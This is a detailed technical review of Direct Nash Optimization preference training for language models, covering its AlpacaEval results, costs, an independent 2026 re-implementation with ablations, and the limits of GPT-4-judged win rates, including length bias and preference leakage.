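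The ratings may also differ less in quality than the DNO paper suggests. Rosset and colleagues write that the self-rewarding model's agreement with human preferences rose from 65% to 80%, but the 65% was the score of a baseline that never served as annotator in the main experiment. The model that labelled the first set of pairs agreed with people 78.7% of the time and the one that labelled the second set 80.4%, but nobody measured GPT-4-Turbo's agreement on the same data.

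Yuan and colleagues wanted to find out how far a model could improve without a stronger one to learn from, while DNO relied on GPT-4-Turbo for both answers and ratings. DNO's higher score shows that a small model with a strong teacher and plenty of data could outperform a much larger model that had neither, but not how much of the difference came from the training algorithm.

The comparison of side effects is also mixed. Rosset and colleagues point out that DNO improved on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, while the self-rewarding model got worse on both. But on GSM8K, the self-rewarding model lost 2.6 points between its first and third iterations, while DNO lost 9.3 points from its starting point.

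## The 600,000-prompt run

The 33% win rate in the DNO paper's abstract comes from a separate run with ten times as many prompts. Rosset and colleagues started from the same one-epoch Orca-2.5 checkpoint as in the UltraFeedback experiment but trained for six iterations instead of three. GPT-4-Turbo was again both teacher and annotator.

The prompts came from six collections: UltraFeedback, UltraChat's synthetic conversations, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the prompts a language model had made harder for Evol-Instruct, MetaMathQA's math problems, and Orca 2. The researchers kept only the prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo write a new gold response to each. They then split the prompts into six parts of roughly 100,000, one for each iteration.

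| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Iteration 1 | 8.96% | 10.67% | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| Iteration 2 | 14.61% | 16.94% | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| Iteration 3 | 21.81% | 26.74% | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| Iteration 4 | 22.93% | 29.08% | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| Iteration 5 | 32.06% | 34.98% | 2,856 | 6.75 |
| Iteration 6 | 33.05% | 34.38% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

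### An uneven climb

The first iteration more than doubled the length of the answers. The raw win rate rose by 3.7 points, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate fell below its starting value. Rosset and colleagues saw a similar jump in length in the UltraFeedback run and regarded it as computation wasted on a spurious signal. After the second iteration, the LC win rate was still below the 15.90% that Orca-2.5 reached with two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

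The fifth iteration added 9.1 LC points, about four-fifths of the total gain after the third. The fourth and sixth added about one point each, which could easily be chance. Rosset and colleagues do not explain the fifth iteration's jump. A change of learning rate or differences between the six sets of prompts could have contributed.

In the 2024 talk, Rosset said that the results "do not saturate" and that more iterations had improved them further. The sixth model did score 11 LC points higher than the third. But the raw win rate fell slightly in the last iteration, so the run doesn't clearly show that a seventh would have helped. It might have, since progress had also seemed to stall at the fourth iteration.

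MT-Bench scores peaked at 7.42 after the second iteration and ended at 6.97. The overall gain from the starting 6.88 is well within the benchmark's noise. In the fifth iteration, when the LC win rate rose the most, the MT-Bench score fell by half a point. Over the whole run, the score for the first turn of each conversation fell from 7.72 to 7.28, while the score for the second turn rose from 6.02 to 6.65. The UltraFeedback run, with a tenth as many prompts, ended at 7.48, so there is no sign on MT-Bench that the extra prompts helped.

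The paper reports accuracy on arithmetic word problems only for the UltraFeedback run, where it fell by nine points. The larger run would have been a useful second test because its prompts included math problems from MetaMathQA.

### The gain in the abstract

The abstract reports a 26-point improvement, from 7% to 33%, but the first figure is the starting model's raw win rate and the second is the final model's length-controlled (LC) win rate. The gain is 27.39 points in raw win rate and 22.29 points in LC win rate. Rosset and colleagues give both gains beside the full results.

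The mismatch matters because the length adjustment raised the starting model's score by 3.8 points and lowered the final model's by 1.3. The first score rose because the starting model's answers were little more than half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which averaged 2,049 characters. The second fell because the final model's answers were about 30% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The gain reported in the abstract is therefore almost four points larger than the length-controlled gain and about one point smaller than the raw gain.

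### The cost

Annotation was the largest expense. In each iteration, GPT-4 processed about 450 million tokens and generated about 60 million, for around $34,000. Sampling five answers to each of the 100,000 prompts took 18 to 24 hours on 80 A100 GPUs and cost about $6,000. Training was the cheapest step, at 12 to 24 hours on 16 GPUs. Rosset and colleagues give no price for it, but at the same rate per GPU-hour as sampling, it would have cost between $600 and $1,600.

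Sampling and annotation cost about $240,000 over six iterations, or 40 cents per prompt. This excludes the cost of the 600,000 gold responses from GPT-4-Turbo, which the paper does not report.

Annotation for the whole run cost about $200,000. Having GPT-4 judge all 15 pairs separately could have raised that to $1 million, because it would have had to read every answer five times.

Rolling back after an annotation error is also expensive. If the researchers discovered after the sixth iteration that the ratings in the second were wrong, they would have to repeat five iterations, at a cost of about $200,000. To save time, Rosset and colleagues suggest annotating answers as soon as they are ready instead of waiting for all the sampling to finish.

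### More iterations or more prompts

The two runs give some support to the researchers' guess that the number of iterations matters more than the number of samples in each. The researchers also suspected that splitting the prompts equally across iterations may not be best, but they didn't test either idea thoroughly.

After three iterations, the larger run had used five times as many prompts as the UltraFeedback run, but the two models scored about the same. The larger run had an LC win rate of 21.81% and a raw win rate of 26.74%, compared with 22.59% and 24.97% for the UltraFeedback run. The larger run pulled ahead only in its fifth iteration, and the UltraFeedback run had no fifth iteration.

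The comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because the prompts also came from different sources. UltraFeedback's prompts may have suited AlpacaEval better than a mixture that included many mathematics problems, and this could have hidden a benefit from the additional data. A better test would be to split the UltraFeedback prompts into six parts of 10,000 and run six iterations. At 40 cents per prompt, sampling and annotation would cost about $24,000, a tenth of their cost in the larger run.

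### How the result ranked in April 2024

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the top of the leaderboard as of 19 March 2024, about two weeks before the DNO paper. With an LC win rate of 33.05%, DNO's model would have ranked seventh, between Claude 3 Sonnet at 34.9% and Mistral Large at 32.7%, which was very high for a model with 7 billion parameters.

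The abstract also says that the model outperformed older versions of GPT-4. On LC win rate, it scored higher than the June 2023 version (30.2%) but lower than the March 2023 version (35.3%). On raw win rate, it was well ahead of both, and also ahead of Claude 3 Opus, which had a raw win rate of 29.0% and an LC win rate of 40.4%.

DNO's lead over other small models was narrower. Snorkel AI's version of Mistral 7B, trained with iterative DPO, had an LC win rate of 30.0% and a raw win rate of 34.9%. It reached these scores by making 16 attempts at each prompt and submitting the best. Another Mistral model, from Contextual AI, had 29.7% and 33.2% without doing this. Both models were trained on preferences from PairRM, the small comparison model that SPPO also used. DNO's best model was about three LC points ahead of these models, which had used a far cheaper annotator.

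### How soon other models passed it

Better results for small models appeared within two months. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) changed the DPO loss to compare the two answers' average log-probability per token, which removes the need for a reference model. The new loss also requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. One round of training with it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's LC win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%. Ordinary DPO reached 40.3% with the same model, so the new loss explains only a small part of the difference from DNO's score.

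The most informative comparison is with their Mistral 7B Instruct model, which reached an LC win rate of 32.1% and a raw win rate of 34.8%, almost the same as DNO's 33.05% and 34.38%. In a single round, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used PairRM to choose the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs. Their model had an advantage because it had already been through extensive instruction tuning and began at 17.1%. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model reached DNO's score without six iterations or GPT-4's ratings.

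*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison for the iterative part of DNO. It also started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and reset the reference model at each iteration. Its annotator was a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on a dataset that GPT-4 had ranked. Over three iterations, the LC win rate rose from 17.7% to 50.5%.

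From the second iteration, they added a length penalty to the DPO loss:

−log σ(βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

Here h is the difference between the two log-ratios, |y| is the length of a response in tokens, and α is 0.02. At the start of an iteration h is zero, so a pair of equally long responses has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. The weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 50 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the preferred response may have been chosen because it was longer.

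The penalty kept the average answer at about 2,000 characters. Without it, answers grew to about 5,600 characters. The raw win rate was higher, at 57.6%, but the LC win rate was only 45.5%. DNO had no such penalty, and Rosset and colleagues wrote that they wished they could control length better. Even with the penalty, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 72.0% to 65.8%.

Scores continued to rise after 2024. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPPO, a reinforcement learning method that raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 59.39% to 80.90%. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) describes DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO that discourages the reference model's default answer when the policy still ranks a training pair in the wrong order. Gemma 2 9B scored 78.22% with DPOP.

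| Published | Method and starting model | LC win rate before | LC win rate after | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | DNO, Orca-2.5 (7B) | 10.76% | 33.05% | 4.1 |
| May 2024 | SimPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 32.1% | 2.3 |
| May 2024 | SimPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 44.7% | 2.3 |
| June 2024 | Iterative DPO with length penalty, OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | 17.7% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
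| Later in 2024 | SimPO, Gemma 2 9B | 51.1% | 72.4% | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | DPPO, Qwen3 4B | 59.39% | 80.90% | 2.9 |
| June 2026 | DPOP, Gemma 2 9B | 51.1% | 78.22% | 3.4 |

Much of the rise reflects better starting models. Before its preference training began, the Qwen3 model was already 26 points ahead of DNO's final model. When the starting model stayed the same, progress was slower. Sun's method brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to 46.35%, less than two points above the SimPO result from two years earlier.

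The methods had different starting points, so the last column shows how much training increased the odds of a win, the ratio of wins to losses. DNO's improvement is the second largest. This somewhat overstates DNO's benefit, because its starting model had only one epoch of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning alone would have brought part of the gain. The largest improvement came from the other method that trained in several rounds, which is mild evidence that iterating helps.

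### Use by others

By November 2026, Tsai and colleagues had found no public implementation of DNO-Prct. Meng and colleagues released SimPO's code and models, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues released their trained model. DNO's cost may have discouraged others from repeating the full run, especially once cheaper methods had matched its score. One of those methods, INPO, is also designed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues report that it brought a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model to an LC win rate of 42.6%, using an open-weight model that compares answers in pairs.

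## The independent re-implementation on Llama and Mistral

Until late 2026, every published DNO result came from one starting model, with GPT-4-Turbo as both teacher and annotator. Tsai and colleagues tried the method on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, training each for three iterations on the UltraFeedback prompts. They did the work at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, between July and December 2024, but the paper didn't appear until November 2026.

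In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the gold responses and rated the candidates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it was also the judge and one of the two opponents. The other was GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The public leaderboard uses a different judge and opponent, so these win rates are not comparable with those from the 2024 experiments.

### Changes to the method

Both students were chat models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas Orca-2.5 had only one epoch of fine-tuning behind it.

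The team trained the Llama and Mistral models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, here of rank 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After each iteration, the team merged the correction into the model and began a new one. LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model to serve as the reference policy π_t, because switching off the correction restores the model from the start of the iteration. But it also limits how much the model can change in one iteration, so the student is less likely to be able to represent the exact target policy.

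The team kept the one-point margin only for student responses that beat the gold response. They also used batches of 32 pairs instead of 64, and usually a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the original. They chose between two learning rates after the first iteration, when the resulting models' win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points. It is unclear from the paper whether they made this comparison on AlpacaEval. If they did, the final scores are somewhat too high.

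### Results for the two models

| Model | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 | Raw vs GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 62.19% | 2,237 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 61.44% | 68.45% | 3,281 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 64.87% | 71.37% | 3,626 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 74.60% | 3,786 |
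| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 37.02% | 37.58% | 66.40% | 54.12% | 2,173 |
| Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 33.73% | 35.47% | 50.86% | 63.35% | 2,417 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.40% | 39.94% | 55.23% | 67.64% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.77% | 5.47% | 18.40% | 18.66% | 1,375 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 9.94% | 10.64% | 33.62% | 35.12% | 2,424 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 13.62% | 13.45% | 38.67% | 40.17% | 5,365 |
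| DNO, iteration 3 | 18.44% | 18.53% | 38.20% | 37.85% | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 7.05% | 5.85% | 23.27% | 24.63% | 1,465 |
| Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 5.37% | 4.98% | 14.76% | 15.69% | 1,804 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1 | 23.09% | 18.76% | 41.78% | 50.68% | 1,464 |

Both students improved against GPT-4o in every iteration. Llama's LC win rate rose by 13.6 points and Mistral's by 11.7, but Mistral's odds of winning tripled while Llama's rose by a factor of 1.8. After three iterations, Llama won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even match.

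Against GPT-4-0613, Mistral stopped improving after the second iteration. Its LC win rate fell by half a point and its raw win rate by 2.3 points, both small enough to be noise. Tsai and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that GPT-4o's gold responses may have made the student write more like GPT-4o, and that the judge might score that style differently depending on the opponent.

The baselines are weaker than they look in the table. The fine-tuning baseline trained on UltraFeedback answers with the highest possible rating, but models from 2023 wrote those answers, and many of those models were worse than the student. Ten epochs of this training lowered Llama's LC win rate to 24.01%. Offline DPO also used UltraFeedback's old answers. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO with little tuning. Both ended below the untrained Llama model, and the team draws no conclusions about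 either method from those runs.

The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family on all four win rates. On raw win rate against GPT-4o, it led by 8.3 points, or about 3.4 standard errors. But the two models were not compared directly, and only the smaller one was trained on the judge's own answers and ratings. The result is also not unusual for this benchmark. Tsai and colleagues point out that the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B, at 44.7%, was also well above Llama 3 70B, at 34.4%, on the public leaderboard. Mistral almost matched Mixtral, a model from the same family with 6.5 times as many parameters, on raw win rate against GPT-4o, but remained behind on the other three measures.

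Fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback answers before DNO did not help. Llama finished with an LC win rate of 44.92% against GPT-4o, about the same as without the extra stage. Mistral finished at 12.58%, nearly six points lower than without it.

### Ratings of the student and the teacher

Tsai and colleagues also repeated the 2024 comparison of the annotator's ratings. Each row below describes the answers the student wrote at the start of an iteration, before training.

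| Student and iteration | Average rating, student / teacher | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Pairs in which a student answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 | 3.28 / 4.86 | 25,093 | 2,373 | 48.8% |
| Llama, 2 | 4.43 / 4.42 | 12,852 | 11,342 | 66.4% |
| Llama, 3 | 4.52 / 4.26 | 6,057 | 7,602 | 71.7% |
| Mistral, 1 | 3.48 / 5.03 | 42,576 | 2,273 | 33.5% |
| Mistral, 2 | 3.93 / 4.63 | 20,450 | 5,518 | 59.8% |
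| Mistral, 3 | 4.13 / 4.66 | 6,268 | 2,581 | 77.0% |

The teacher's ratings fell again, by 0.6 points in the Llama run. This was a larger drop than in 2024, though harder prompts in the later iterations may explain part of this.

In the last column, a Mistral answer won 77% of the pairs by the third iteration, but most of these wins were over another Mistral answer. In direct comparisons between the teacher and Mistral that met the margin, the teacher won more than twice as often, even though the margin was lower for Mistral.

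For Llama, the ratings agree with the benchmark better than they did in 2024. The model that entered the third iteration had a slightly higher average rating than GPT-4o and won 44.7% of their AlpacaEval comparisons. The 2024 student also had the higher rating at that stage, but it won only about one comparison in five.

### Open-weight annotators

GPT-4o's ratings are a recurring expense, so the team tried replacing them with ratings from a larger open-weight model in the student's family. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated Llama's answers, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, rated Mistral's.

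| Student and annotator | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 | Raw vs GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4o | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 74.60% |
| Llama, Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13% | 47.45% | 58.91% | 71.80% |
| Mistral, GPT-4o | 18.44% | 18.53% | 38.20% | 37.85% |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 16.30% | 17.81% | 38.71% | 39.09% |

Against GPT-4o, the open-weight annotators preserved 62% of the LC gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. They preserved about 94% of the raw win rate gain for both. The largest loss was in Llama's LC win rate against GPT-4-0613, where only 45% of the gain remained. GPT-4o may have rated the answers more accurately, or its ratings may have trained the student to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly as a judge, and these runs can't show which.

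With Mistral Large 2 as annotator, nearly all the improvement came in the first iteration. The LC win rate against GPT-4o was 16.40% after one iteration, 14.29% after two and 16.30% after three. Tsai and colleagues noticed that this annotator's replies were less consistently formatted but did not count how many they had to discard. The paper also reports the same average answer length, 5,365 characters, for both Mistral runs after the second iteration, which is probably a copying error.

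More seriously, the team did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. If it was GPT-4o, the student still had a proprietary teacher. Tsai and colleagues therefore claim only that an open-weight model can do the rating. GPT-4o rated the answers in their run without gold responses, so none of their DNO runs is known to have avoided GPT-4o altogether.

### Removing one part at a time

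The team tested the parts of DNO-Prct on Llama, with GPT-4o as annotator. These tests used a different configuration from the main one, and the team also ran the full procedure in that configuration for comparison.

| Variant | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 | Raw vs GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | 69.46% | 64.21% | 5,324 |
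| No gold response | 36.97% | 40.91% | 55.36% | 66.15% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always preferred | 35.17% | 41.99% | 50.30% | 66.81% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.16% | 60.51% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.00% | 41.61% | 50.10% | 67.45% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the LC win rate against GPT-4o by between 5.9 and 8.9 points. Always preferring the teacher is the rule from the 2024 SPIN baseline, and accepting only the teacher's wins is the DNO-Restrictive rule. The three pair rules rank in the same order on LC win rate as they did in 2024, with the full rule first, then DNO-Restrictive, then SPIN.

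The run without look-back started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, so the fair comparison is with the run that fine-tuned Llama before DNO. Relative to that run, removing look-back lowered the LC win rate by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5 points. Both runs followed the same procedure in the first iteration, when there were no earlier pairs to reuse. After that iteration, the run with look-back had an LC win rate of 36.85%, higher than the 35.00% the other run reached after all three. Two more rounds of fresh samples without look-back therefore seem not to have improved the LC win rate, although the raw win rate was about three points higher.

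The student model may have reverted to its earlier behavior, which look-back is meant to prevent, but the team could not check this because it looked only at overall scores.

The number of responses sampled from the student made little difference:

| Student responses per prompt | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
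| 1 | 44.90% | 39.68% | 4,025 | 2,708 | 0 |
| 3 | 45.96% | 41.37% | 14,984 | 5,569 | 7,793 |
| 5 | 43.90% | 41.77% | 20,978 | 14,167 | 33,379 |
| 7 | 44.15% | 38.75% | 14,145 | 9,060 | 45,614 |

The LC win rates vary by only 2.1 points and show no trend, although the number of pairs grew tenfold between one response and five. The number of pairs between teacher and student fell by a third from five responses to seven, when it should have risen. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores, and may have done so more often when a query contained eight candidates.

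The 2024 experiment left open whether DNO's advantage comes from the student's wins over the teacher or from comparisons between the student's own answers. The run with one response per prompt also bears on this question, because it had no comparisons between student answers and its LC win rate was still 44.90%. Training only on the teacher's wins gave 37.98%, and training only on comparisons between student answers, as the run without gold responses did, gave 36.97%. These results support the view of Rosset and colleagues that the student should learn from the cases where it beats the teacher. They also suggest that DNO-Prct might work about as well with one student response instead of five, which would take less compute.

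The raw win rates do not support either conclusion. They were 39.68%, 38.62% and 40.91% for the same three runs, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

### Raw and length-controlled rankings

The same problem affects most of the ablations. Against GPT-4o, the four reduced variants had raw win rates between 38.6% and 42.0%, compared with 41.8% for the full procedure. Against GPT-4-0613, three of the four variants beat the full procedure. The case for the full procedure's components therefore depends on the length adjustment.

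Dubois and colleagues designed the adjustment to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(the model wins on prompt x) = σ( a + φ tanh(Δ/s) + bγ_x ).

Here a measures the model's overall strength against the opponent, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The difficulty of the prompt is γ_x, and b is how much that difficulty affects this model. The LC win rate is the average prediction with the length term removed.

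Each model has its own coefficient φ. If a model usually writes longer answers than its opponent and wins more often when the difference is large, φ is positive and the adjustment lowers its score. If its longest answers tend to lose, φ is negative and the adjustment raises the score. Two models with the same average length and raw win rate can therefore have quite different LC win rates.

Two runs in the ablations had similar response lengths and raw win rates against GPT-4o, but their length-controlled (LC) win rates were nine points apart. The run without gold responses averaged 2,648 characters, with a raw win rate of 40.91% and an LC win rate of 36.97%. The full procedure with three student responses averaged 2,700 characters, with a raw win rate of 41.37% and an LC win rate of 45.96%.

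The difference could be real, since training with gold responses, which are usually shorter than the student's, may have taught the model to win without relying on length. But a model could also gain from the adjustment by rambling on prompts it would have lost anyway. In the main Llama run, about 5% of the answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, and the model trained with the full procedure in the ablations wrote even longer answers on average. Comparing wins and losses among answers of similar length would help separate these explanations.

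Between the second and third iterations of the run that began with fine-tuning, the average answer grew from 2,285 to 4,342 characters. The raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell by 3.1 points while the length-controlled (LC) win rate rose by 13.9, so the jump calls for caution. The choice of measure matters just as much for the full procedure in the ablations, which improved on the untrained model's win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 19.8 points with the length adjustment but only 2.0 points without it.

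### Single runs and separate configurations

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they did not directly measure how much repeated runs would differ. Two other studies, both from 2026, give a rough idea. *Learning Where It Matters*, a paper on a new preference loss, includes three runs of SimPO on Mistral 7B Instruct that differ only in random seed. Their LC win rates were 30.44%, 30.88% and 33.01%, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper on choosing which answers to compare, used LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five seeds per method. The standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.6 points for DPO and 3.6 points for both SimPO and IPO.

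The DPO runs improved on the starting model by about 3 points, while the SimPO and IPO runs improved by 27 and 30. Methods that change a model more may vary more from run to run. DNO's gain is between these, so its variability might be too, but each DNO iteration also carries over the random variation of the previous one.

The standard deviation of a difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run. If DNO's standard deviation is 1.4 points, the LC losses in the ablations are at least three standard deviations of such a difference, so chance is unlikely to explain them. If it is 3.6 points, even the 9.9-point loss from removing look-back is less than two standard deviations. The LC win rates of the four runs with different numbers of student responses have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, which supports the smaller figure.

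However, separate configurations produced larger differences. The main Llama run and the full procedure in the ablations used nominally the same method. Their LC win rates against GPT-4o were only 1.4 points apart, but their raw win rates differed by 6.5 points against GPT-4o and by 10.4 against GPT-4-0613, more than any component appeared to contribute on that measure. The six-point LC gap between the margin sweep and the ablations is another example. Comparisons across configurations are therefore unreliable, even when the settings look the same.

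All the runs used the same random seed, but that would not make them repeatable. When the *ActiveUltraFeedback* team repeated DPO five times with one seed, small differences in how the GPUs rounded and ordered their calculations still gave a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The components can also interact. For example, removing gold responses takes away the teacher's answers and also changes the number of pairs and the kinds of comparison they contain. The LC losses from the four ablations add up to 30 points, more than the full procedure's gain of 12, so they cannot be separate contributions to that gain.

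### The cost and the missing control

A full run on the 63,967 prompts used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write gold responses and half to rate candidates. Tsai and colleagues do not report the cost in dollars. The run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. In each iteration, sampling took three to four hours, rating about two hours with parallel requests, and training six to eight hours.

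Sampling took about 0.6 to 0.75 GPU-hours per thousand prompts, compared with 14 to 19 in the 600,000-prompt run of 2024, for the same number of student responses and models of similar size. Tsai and colleagues used vLLM, software designed for fast text generation, which may explain part of the difference.

At this cost, it would be affordable to run the most important missing experiment, a comparison of DNO's repeated sampling with a single large round of sampling from the starting model. Nobody has shown that repeated sampling does better. Llama gained 7.3 LC points in its first iteration and another 6.3 in the next two, but those later iterations also added new prompts and more training. The offline DPO baseline doesn't provide this comparison, because its answers came from other models and it had no gold responses from GPT-4o.

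Tsai and colleagues say they would need a control that runs offline DPO from the same starting model on pairs built as in DNO's first iteration, with the same prompts, gold responses, pair rule and number of updates. DNO-Lookahead, from the 2024 experiment, came closest, but it trained the starting model on answers from later models. For the control, the starting model would have to answer the two-thirds of the prompts it didn't see in the first iteration. Rating those answers would take about 43,000 more calls to GPT-4o. Including sampling and a matched amount of training, the experiment would take roughly 28 to 36 hours on the same four GPUs.

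A second control would fine-tune the student directly on GPT-4o's gold responses. Part of DNO's gain may come simply from access to a better teacher's answers, given the 2024 results from Sharma and colleagues. The team had already generated all 63,967 gold responses, and this control would need no ratings.

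## What win rates judged by GPT-4 can show

Nearly all the evidence for DNO comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. A higher win rate could mean that the answers improved, or only that they became longer or more like the judge's own.

### How AlpacaEval 2.0 works

The benchmark's 805 prompts represent requests people made to a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The default opponent is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

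The raw win rate is easy to manipulate through length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, but only 22.9% when they told it to be concise. The length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The regression behind this estimate includes the difficulty of each prompt, which Dubois and colleagues calculate from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the remaining terms to one model at a time, so a new entry doesn't change older scores. They also put a weak penalty on the length coefficient to make the score harder to game. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only the strong ones that were about as long as the opponent's, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. With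 this trick, GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 3.7% but an LC win rate of 25.9%, which the penalty reduced to 12.2%.

Dubois and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement using Chatbot Arena, where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the length adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank models of very different ability. It is much weaker evidence about gaps of a few points between versions of one model, which most of the DNO ablations measure.

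The correlation also applies only to the default judge and opponent. The 2024 DNO study used both, but Tsai and colleagues changed the judge, its prompt and the opponents, and they acknowledge that nobody has established the correlation for their version. Even with the default settings, a correlation across models in general may not hold for a model trained on the judge's ratings. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues in which a model that gave the same answer to every prompt reached an LC win rate of 86.5%.

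Overlap between the training and test prompts is a smaller concern. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts word for word in UltraFeedback, which could affect a win rate by at most 1.6 points. They did not search for near-duplicates.

Researchers were still using AlpacaEval 2.0 in 2026. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) used it unmodified to test a statistical method on 12 models from 2024 and 2025, and papers on preference training still reported LC win rates. But the best small models in those papers now beat the 2023 opponent about four times in five, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Other benchmarks are also saturated, and *SEAL* (2026) examines whether a language model acting as a "meta-judge" could make them useful again. AlpacaEval is still convenient for comparing training methods on small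 models, but it is a poor measure of the strongest models.

### One model in four roles

GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2026 each served as teacher, annotator, judge and opponent. In the main 2026 runs, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the student and the iteration.

Training on GPT-4o's answers and ratings probably makes the student more like GPT-4o. If GPT-4o favours answers that resemble its own, the resemblance itself would raise the student's win rate. This would distort the measured gain more than a bias that affected the student equally before and after training. Using GPT-4-0613 as a second opponent doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o is still the judge.

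Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models that have learned from it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged comparisons between the resulting students.

Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, in a comparison with the student of teacher j. The average of the two judges' verdicts on student i is A_i = (W_ii + W_ij)/2. The preference leakage score is

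½ [ (W_ii − A_i)/A_i + (W_jj − A_j)/A_j ].

For example, if each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. The results varied greatly between pairs of teachers:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral 7B, average of two benchmarks | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, average of two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
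| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 18.4% | 23.6% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.4% | −0.1% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 19.8% | 16.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The second benchmark is Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Tsai and colleagues cite a leakage score of about 24% when the teacher and judge are the same model, but that figure comes from one student and one pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, there was almost no leakage.

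The score measures only how much the two judges disagree, so a score near zero doesn't prove that either is fair, since both might favour the same style. Gemini would therefore probably be a more informative outside judge for DNO than Llama 3.3. A high score is also ambiguous, because a teacher with different standards of quality would both write and reward a different kind of answer.

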